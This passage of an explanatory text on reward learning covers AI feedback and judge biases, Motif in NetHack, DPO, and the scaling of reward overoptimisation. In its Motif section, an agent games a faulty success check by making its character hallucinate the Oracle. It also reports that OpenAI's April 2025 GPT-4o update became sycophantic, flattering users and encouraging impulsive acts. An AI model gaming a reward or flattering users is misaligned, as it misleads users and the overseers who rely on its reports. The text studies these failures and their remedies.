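which is lowest at a gap of about 0.85. This is the same as the average loss over ten annotators of whom seven chose A, so a soft label can show how close a pair is, which a single human vote cannot. However, the 0.70 is one model's confidence. It matches the share of people who would choose A only if the judge's probabilities track human opinion.

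*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a simpler rule for judges that give only a verdict. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and if it picks a different answer the second time, the developer records a tie or passes the pair to a person. Neither rule corrects a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

### Motif: AI feedback in a video game

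An LLM judge can also supply rewards for an agent in a game, if the game describes events in words. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels, about 10% to 20% of screens show a short message, such as one reporting that a door has opened. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) turned a language model's preferences between such messages into a reward.

The researchers first collected messages from agents at many stages of training, to cover both poor and competent play. The chat version of Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta, then compared the messages in pairs. The researchers prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages and answer with the first, the second or neither. Allowing "neither" reduced mistaken labels when the model was uncertain. Pairs of identical messages got this label automatically.

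Next, the researchers fitted a small neural network that reads a message character by character and outputs a reward. For "first" and "second" labels, its cross-entropy loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the first message winning, the loss for a "neither" label is

$$-\log\sqrt{P(1-P)}=-\tfrac12\log P-\tfrac12\log(1-P).$$

The slope of this loss is $-\frac{1}{2P}+\frac{1}{2(1-P)}$, which is zero only when $P=1-P$, so the best fit is $P=0.5$. Both messages then get equal rewards, as for ties in *WebGPT*. The loss rises as $P$ moves away from 0.5 in either direction, reaching 0.780 at $P=0.7$ and 1.204 at $P=0.9$.

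The researchers made two changes to the network's output $r$ before using it as a reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}=\begin{cases} r/N^{\beta} & \text{if } r\ge\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ sets low rewards to zero, which reduces the noise from the judge's mistakes. $N$ counts how many times the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta=3$, a message worth 1.2 the first time is worth 0.15 the second time and 0.04 the third, so the agent gains little by repeating the same event. PPO trained the agent to maximise this reward, either alone or added to the game's reward.

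An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained to maximise the score. The score-trained agent rushed down to dangerous levels before it was strong enough to survive them. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. Motif's reward still depended indirectly on the game score, because the agents that generated the messages had trained on that score.

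On the oracle task, the agent gets 50 points for finding a character called the Oracle, who is more than five levels down, and no points before that. With both rewards combined, the agent passed the success test about 30% of the time, but usually without reaching the real Oracle. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Klissarov and colleagues also redirected the agent by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt. Telling the judge to prefer agents that maximise their gold roughly doubled the gold collected, and telling it to prefer combat increased monster kills by 150%. Telling it to prefer going deeper into the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

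### Other ways to get a reward from a language model

Motif left open whether comparisons are the best way to get a reward from a language model. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested comparisons against three alternatives. In the first, the model writes a number for each observation. In the second, it writes code that calculates the reward. In the third, it supplies *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the reward is the similarity between the embeddings of what the agent observes and of a description of the goal. The tests covered hard web-browsing tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot arms. The agents received no other reward.

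Only comparisons produced a successful reward in all four domains. Embeddings did worst. Code did well only when the program had suitable variables, and it could match comparisons when the model also had enough information about how the environment worked. Written numbers were nearly as good as comparisons on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack.

Lee and colleagues found direct scores at least as good as labels, but their judge scored single summaries and replies. They also averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using a single written score. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

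Language models were also better at judging play than at playing. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to choose actions itself, it kept up with the feedback-trained agents only on the web tasks, even though less capable open models had supplied the feedback. One advantage of the feedback is that it rewards progress early. In a small grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the environment gave a reward only at the goal. The reward learned from comparisons also rewarded picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned the task much faster.

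Feedback was much less useful when the AI model misinterpreted the images it was given. On a robot task called sweep-into, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time. It did much better after the researchers fine-tuned the AI model on as few as about 100 captioned images of the task.

The timing of the labels can matter too. In NetHack, the researchers replaced Motif's count of repeated messages with an instruction in the judge's prompt to avoid repetitive play. This worked about as well as the count, but only when the judge saw sequences of observations and kept labelling new play during training. Performance collapsed when the researchers collected the labels in advance.

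### Separate skills and labels during play

A single reward is poorly suited to a game that calls for different behaviour at different times. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate reward function for each of five NetHack skills, including exploring a level, finding the stairs down and trading with shopkeepers. The researchers described each skill in plain language, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled pairs of observations for each one. The game's messages did not contain enough information to tell the skills apart, so the researchers also showed Llama the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how the situation had changed over 100 steps.

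A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote Python functions that decide when each skill may start, when it should stop and which one to use next. When a user describes a new task, this model writes new code to combine the existing skills, with no further training. MaestroMotif largely outperformed earlier methods, including those trained on each task, across navigation, interaction and multi-stage tasks. A person can read the code that switches between skills, but not the reward for each skill, which is still a neural network.

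Motif also needed a set of messages before training could begin, which took a billion steps of play to collect. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed that stage with a system called ONI. A language model on a separate machine labels messages from the agent's latest games while training continues. The model is far slower than the game, so it typically labelled no more than 0.04% of observations.

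ONI can turn these labels into a reward in several ways. In *retrieval*, the judge marks messages as helpful or unhelpful, and the agent gets a reward whenever a message already marked helpful appears again. In *classification*, a network learns to predict the same marks for messages the judge has not seen. In *ranking*, the judge compares pairs of messages, as in Motif. Classification matched Motif's performance on every task except the oracle task, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because their tests covered only the early part of the game, where few different messages appear. Yes-or-no labels may be enough for such tasks.

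The learned network was more valuable when labels were scarce. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval performed much worse, while classification did about as well as before. The judge's size seemed to matter less than it had in the original Motif experiments, where larger versions of Llama 2 gave agents higher success rates. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 70-billion one on the two tasks they tried.

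### How AI labels compare with human ones

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people. Its agreement across all summary pairs is probably lower, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. On dialogue, its best results were 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74% versus 79% on summaries, and 68% versus 76% on helpfulness). The resulting policies were still equally good, which is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the policy it will produce.

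Several papers from 2026 question how much developers can learn about an AI judge from its rate of agreement with human labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target because they contain the annotators' biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that LLM judges differ in what they prefer. Answer length biased three of its four judges but not the fourth, Skywork. A developer who looks only at agreement rates could miss this difference.

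AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06, including showing each pair twice, while a human label cost $0.67. The estimate leaves out training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the judge. In 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* still describes LLM judges as faster and cheaper than people, but less reliable in specialised fields and less sensitive to subjective nuance.

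*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures a judge's biases using pairs of answers that ought to be ties. For position bias, the two answers are identical. For length bias, one answer is an expanded version of the other, and for style bias, one uses markdown and the other plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the feature minus the share against it. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and calls the rest ties would score 0.40 for length.

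One bias can look like another in these tests. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 length pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would score $34/50-16/50=0.36$ for length bias, unless the test included every pair in both orders.

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing, is harder to detect because a judge may prefer its own answer simply for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers this bias particularly worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *Judging the Judges* tries to separate bias from quality by comparing answers of supposedly equal quality from different model families, but the test works only if the answers really are equally good.

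### Do AI labels only pass on the judge's preferences?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that AI labels replace the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that an AI judge would. Collecting more AI labels reduces random error, but it brings the reward model closer to the judge's preferences rather than people's. Suppose people are evenly split on a certain kind of pair, but the judge prefers the longer answer with probability 0.70. Even a million such labels would teach the reward model to score the longer answer 0.85 higher. People have biases too, but annotators differ, so some of their individual biases cancel out.

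Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to copy another. They warn that the judge may pass on its biases, which reinforcement learning may then amplify. In fields such as medicine, law and employment, they would keep carefully trained human experts as the standard.

A policy can improve by training on labels from a judge no more capable than itself, which suggests that training does more than copy the judge. In the same study, a judge the same size as the policy agreed with human labels on only 63% of pairs, but people preferred the summaries of the policy trained on its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time. In the direct-scoring test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A language model, like a person judging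 a backflip, seems able to recognise better behaviour than it usually produces.

Developers can also choose which preferences the AI judge applies, using written principles in Constitutional AI and prompts in Motif. Human labels pass on the preferences of particular people too, as they did in InstructGPT.

These replies show that AI labels contain useful information, but the labels may still carry the judge's biases. A policy can improve overall while learning to write longer answers than people want. In Lee and colleagues' study, summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels, 161 with human labels and 132 for the baseline. Both kinds of label led to longer summaries, so this bias, at least, was not unique to the AI judge.

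A more practical response is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's and correct for the differences. *DIAL* (2026) estimates and removes the effect of order on several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring their combined verdicts closer to human preferences. *A Statistical Perspective* describes similar work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data. It adds that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason. Developers can find where a judge is inconsistent by swapping the order of a pair, but they need human comparisons to find where its verdicts differ from what people want.

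## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its answers at first. If training continues long enough, the answers get worse even though the reward model's scores keep rising. This is called *overoptimisation*. It happens because the reward model learned from one set of answers, and the policy moves towards answers unlike them, where the scores are less reliable. Developers usually try to prevent it by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

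### Reward minus a penalty for change

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty also helps keep the policy's answers varied, since without it the policy may give only a single high-scoring answer.

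The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ to give a weight, which is then divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of the weights over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With $\beta=1$, A's weight is $0.9\times e^0=0.90$ and B's is $0.1\times e^2=0.74$, so B's probability rises to $0.74/1.64=45\%$. With $\beta=0.5$, B's weight is $0.1\times e^4=5.46$ and its probability rises to 86%.

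Adding a constant to both scores would not change these probabilities, so it does no harm that comparisons cannot determine the constant for each prompt. Errors in the gap between scores are more serious. If B were really no better than A but the reward model had overrated it by 2, the policy would still give B 86% of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

The formula also limits what training can achieve. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that if an output's probability starts at zero, it stays at zero. If the reward is either 0 or 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before, which is about 7.4 times at $\beta=0.5$.

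### PPO, best-of-N and DPO

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a language model directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error, making the tokens in better-than-expected answers more likely and those in worse ones less likely. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. If $\beta=0.1$ and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the starting model gave it 0.1, the penalty for that token is $0.1\times\log 5=0.16$.

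Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, but each answer costs N times as much to produce. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the starting model of at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.91 for 1,000. The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms.

To train a policy without a separate reward model, Rafailov and colleagues, who devised DPO, rearranged the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

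$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

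In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, the probability of B rose from 0.10 to 0.45 and that of A fell from 0.90 to 0.55. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is 1.51 for B and −0.49 for A. These differ by 2.00, the original gap in reward. DPO therefore still learns a reward, which is implicit in how the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO and was much simpler to run.

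### How overoptimisation grows

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

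The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance, these formulas fitted the gold score for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and $b$ is unrelated to the KL weight $\beta$. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the policy improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast the proxy's errors undo the improvement. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples, and falls to 0.75 by $d=3$, which takes about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close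 to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies reached a higher peak gold score, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same while $b$ fell. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, probably because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

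Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-N did to achieve the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, since a large change to the policy can be unrelated to the reward and a small change can matter.

Part of the lost improvement comes from random error. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. When the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. But this kind of error can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but a policy can keep lengthening its answers after the extra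 length stops helping.

The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. Real labellers can also choose answers that merely appear to be what they want, and the experiment would not detect that error.

### What later work changed

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

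The effect of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that moves by $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, or two standard deviations when $K=2$. The data set a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

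To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

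The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both curves fitted far better than curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, so the conclusion that returns diminish quickly is much safer than the exact formula. The tests selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

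### Motif and the imaginary Oracle

A learned reward that works well alone can still lead to bad behaviour when developers combine it with another reward. Motif's reward, learned from a language model's preferences between NetHack messages, generally produced sensible play. Agents trained on the game score killed their own pet 99.4% of the time, partly because this earned points, while agents trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time.

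In the oracle task, the agent trained on both Motif's reward and the game's own passed the success test about 30% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it played and found that it almost never went past the first level of the dungeon, though the real Oracle is much deeper.

The agent had learned to hallucinate the Oracle instead. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which makes a NetHack character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures from the game. The agent then approached another monster without attacking it, although the monster might attack first. If the agent survived and the monster changed to look like the Oracle before the hallucination ended, the game recorded a success.

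Agents trained on the game's reward alone did not discover this trick, and Motif's reward alone gave no bonus for finding the Oracle, real or imaginary. With both rewards, the agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and the game's reward gave it a bonus for using those skills to exploit a faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. The game's programmed check only tested whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so a reward written as code can still be exploited.

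The behaviour was also hard to predict. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the new agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Agents trained on another version of the task, in which success did not count while the agent was hallucinating, still found the Oracle, though less often. The flaw was therefore easy to fix, but the success rate alone did not reveal it.

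### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

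OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update trained with a reward made of several weighted signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Other changes included better use of memory and of more recent data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

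Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 1.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores $0.8-0.3=0.5$ higher overall. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer scores $0.75-0.5=0.25$ higher, even though neither signal has changed.

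As in Motif, each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from user ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that had learned to get too many of them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It committed to measuring sycophancy before releases and to delaying models with behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

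### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives clearer evidence about the reward. It reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in odd metaphors. After GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

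OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal was meant only to encourage the Nerdy personality, but it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The reward signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also became more common without them, at nearly the same relative rate. The habit probably spread further when some of the policy's answers became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it needed an extra instruction to keep goblins out of its coding answers. The trait was mostly harmless. It was also much easier to detect than a slight tendency to agree with users,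 because an unusual word can be counted.

### How well the remedies work

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, a larger penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score without any measurable gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

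Later results are similar. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against an LLM judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was about the same at every weight. *ARMOR* (2026) studied a stage of training where overoptimisation had already appeared. There, a weight of 0.1 allowed a brief improvement before training became unstable.

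*ARMOR* explains that a policy can concentrate on a few shortcuts and incur only a small KL penalty if the starting model already used them sometimes. In the earlier example, a policy that always gave answer B would have a KL divergence of only $\log 10=2.3$ nats, because the starting model chose B 10% of the time. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer was for the starting model, not on whether the answer is bad.

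Stopping early still helps if developers know when to stop, but in practice they have no gold score to show where the peak is. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the allowed KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data would then justify only about 0.7 nats of additional KL.

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Developers can use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. If four models score an answer about 3 and a fifth scores it 0.4, using the lowest score stops the policy from gaining much from an answer that may only look good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles partly because using a bigger reward model, which also helps, is not always feasible. A second study, by Eisenstein and others, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating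 it. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and an answer that all five overrate will still get a high score.

Collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers deals with the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kind of answers it has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

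$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the extra gain from repeating the process. It grows slowly, so going from three rounds to nine adds only as much as going from one to three. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but it never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for the policy to improve.

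New labels correct a reward model's mistakes about what its labellers prefer, but they don't change those preferences. For example, more thumbs-up ratings for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could easily have rewarded the same agreeable answers.

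## Why is a trained reward model hard to interpret?

OpenAI compared a reward signal's scores for answers with and without the word "goblin" and found that it favoured answers with the word. Developers usually have to study a reward model indirectly like this because the trained network contains no list of criteria they could check beforehand. Some of the difficulty comes from the network and some from the comparisons used to train it, which record what people chose but not why.

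### Reading, explaining and predicting scores

A developer might want to read a reward model's criteria, explain why a particular answer got its score, or predict how the model will score new kinds of answers.

It is close to impossible to read a trained reward model's criteria from its weights. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which are produced by billions of weights in the earlier layers. If those numbers stood for things like politeness or factual errors, the final layer's weights would be the criteria. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward of this kind, in which a positive weight shows that the reward encourages a named feature. In the paper's own experiments, however, the features were a language model's internal representations, and nobody had given the individual numbers a meaning.

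It is sometimes possible to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such explanations, each naming a behaviour that was more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer. They then had that behaviour added to the lower-scoring answer and removed from the higher-scoring one. They counted an explanation as confirmed only if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Language models trained using the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Some failures may be due to the edits, which can change more than the named behaviour, but plausible explanations clearly still need to be tested.

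Anyone with access to a reward model can run it to get the score of a particular answer, but this doesn't show how it would score answers that nobody has thought to test. Testing every possible answer is feasible only when answers are very short. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-token answer to a question. Two of the model families they studied share about 85,500 tokens. Those tokens can form more than 7 billion two-token answers, and a policy in training can produce answers hundreds of tokens long.

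### Length or accuracy?

Annotators often have reasons for their choices, and InstructGPT's annotators recorded some of theirs, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer they preferred. Training can therefore teach the reward model to use any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not the annotators cared about it.

Suppose that each of four prompts asks five factual questions, and an annotator compares two answers to each prompt.

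| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 words, 5 correct | 80 words, 3 correct |
| 2 | 240 words, 4 correct | 190 words, 3 correct |
| 3 | 210 words, 5 correct | 60 words, 2 correct |
| 4 | 130 words, 3 correct | 80 words, 2 correct |

Suppose one reward function gives a point for every 50 words and another gives a point for every correct answer. In four comparisons, both produce gaps of 2, 1, 3 and 1 between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. Both therefore have the same average loss, 0.20, and we can't tell from the data which one to choose. Any weighted average of the two fits just as well.

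A 40-word answer that gets all five questions right scores 0.8 under the length reward, and a 240-word answer that gets two right scores 4.8, so the short answer has a 2% chance of winning. Under the accuracy reward, they score 5 and 2, and the short answer has a 95% chance. Under an equal mixture of the two rewards, it has a 38% chance.

A million more comparisons in which length and accuracy rise together in this way would not distinguish the length reward from the accuracy reward. A test on held-out pairs from the same source would not either, since both rewards would get the same result. A single comparison in which the annotator picks the short, correct answer would be far more useful, because its loss is 4.02 under the length reward and 0.05 under the accuracy reward. But a developer has to suspect the problem before collecting such a comparison.

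Which reward a network learns then depends on its starting point and on how training works. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Length is much simpler to detect than accuracy, so a network probably learns to reward length first.

In real answers, length is hard to separate from other traits that affect reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more information. Longer answers also tend to be more sycophantic. In one experiment the paper describes, a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward only one of these traits also showed more of the other.

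### What unlimited comparisons would settle

More varied data would separate length from accuracy, but some uncertainty can remain however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what could be learned about a reward function from unlimited data. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a group of functions but not to a single one.

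How precisely preferences determine a reward depends on what people compare. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and can compare any pieces of a trajectory, including a single step against no step at all, their choices determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. If they compare only complete trajectories, many different rewards fit their choices equally well. For example, suppose an agent in a game has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gives 10 points at the goal, while another gives 4 for the key, 3 for the door and 3 for the goal. If later points count as much as earlier ones, every run that reaches the goal earns 10 points under both, so comparing those runs cannot distinguish the two rewards.

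The general rule, called *potential shaping*, turns a reward $R$ into an equivalent one:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here the action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function $\Phi$ can give each state any value, as long as it is zero where a run ends and the same in every starting state. An agent that picks up the key and then does nothing gradually loses the early points, because each idle step subtracts $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so it does no harm in training. But it can mislead a person who reads the reward, who might see 4 points for the key and conclude that the annotators valued keys.

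Annotators who sometimes choose the worse option reveal more about the rewards than annotators who never do, because under the Bradley–Terry model the rate of such choices depends on how far apart two rewards are. If annotators always choose the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, their ranking of three outcomes would be the same whether the rewards were 10, 4 and 0 or 10, 6 and 0. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second.

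Demonstrations narrow down the reward less than almost any other kind of data that Skalse and colleagues studied. An expert's behaviour shows which actions are best but little about how much worse the others are. This missing information matters most when a developer reuses the reward in a new environment. If the reward can depend on the state that an action leads to, a reward inferred from demonstrations could have almost any average value for an action whose consequences have changed. Comparisons constrain the reward better, but they provide no information about steps that could not happen in the original environment.

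For a chatbot, the run is a single answer, so unlimited comparisons of all possible answers would leave only a harmless constant for each prompt undetermined. The theory therefore gives little reason to blame comparisons themselves. In practice, though, annotators see a tiny, unrepresentative share of the possible answers, and Skalse and colleagues left limited data to future work. They also assumed that people choose exactly as the model describes, which real annotators don't.

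### What reward models turn out to prefer

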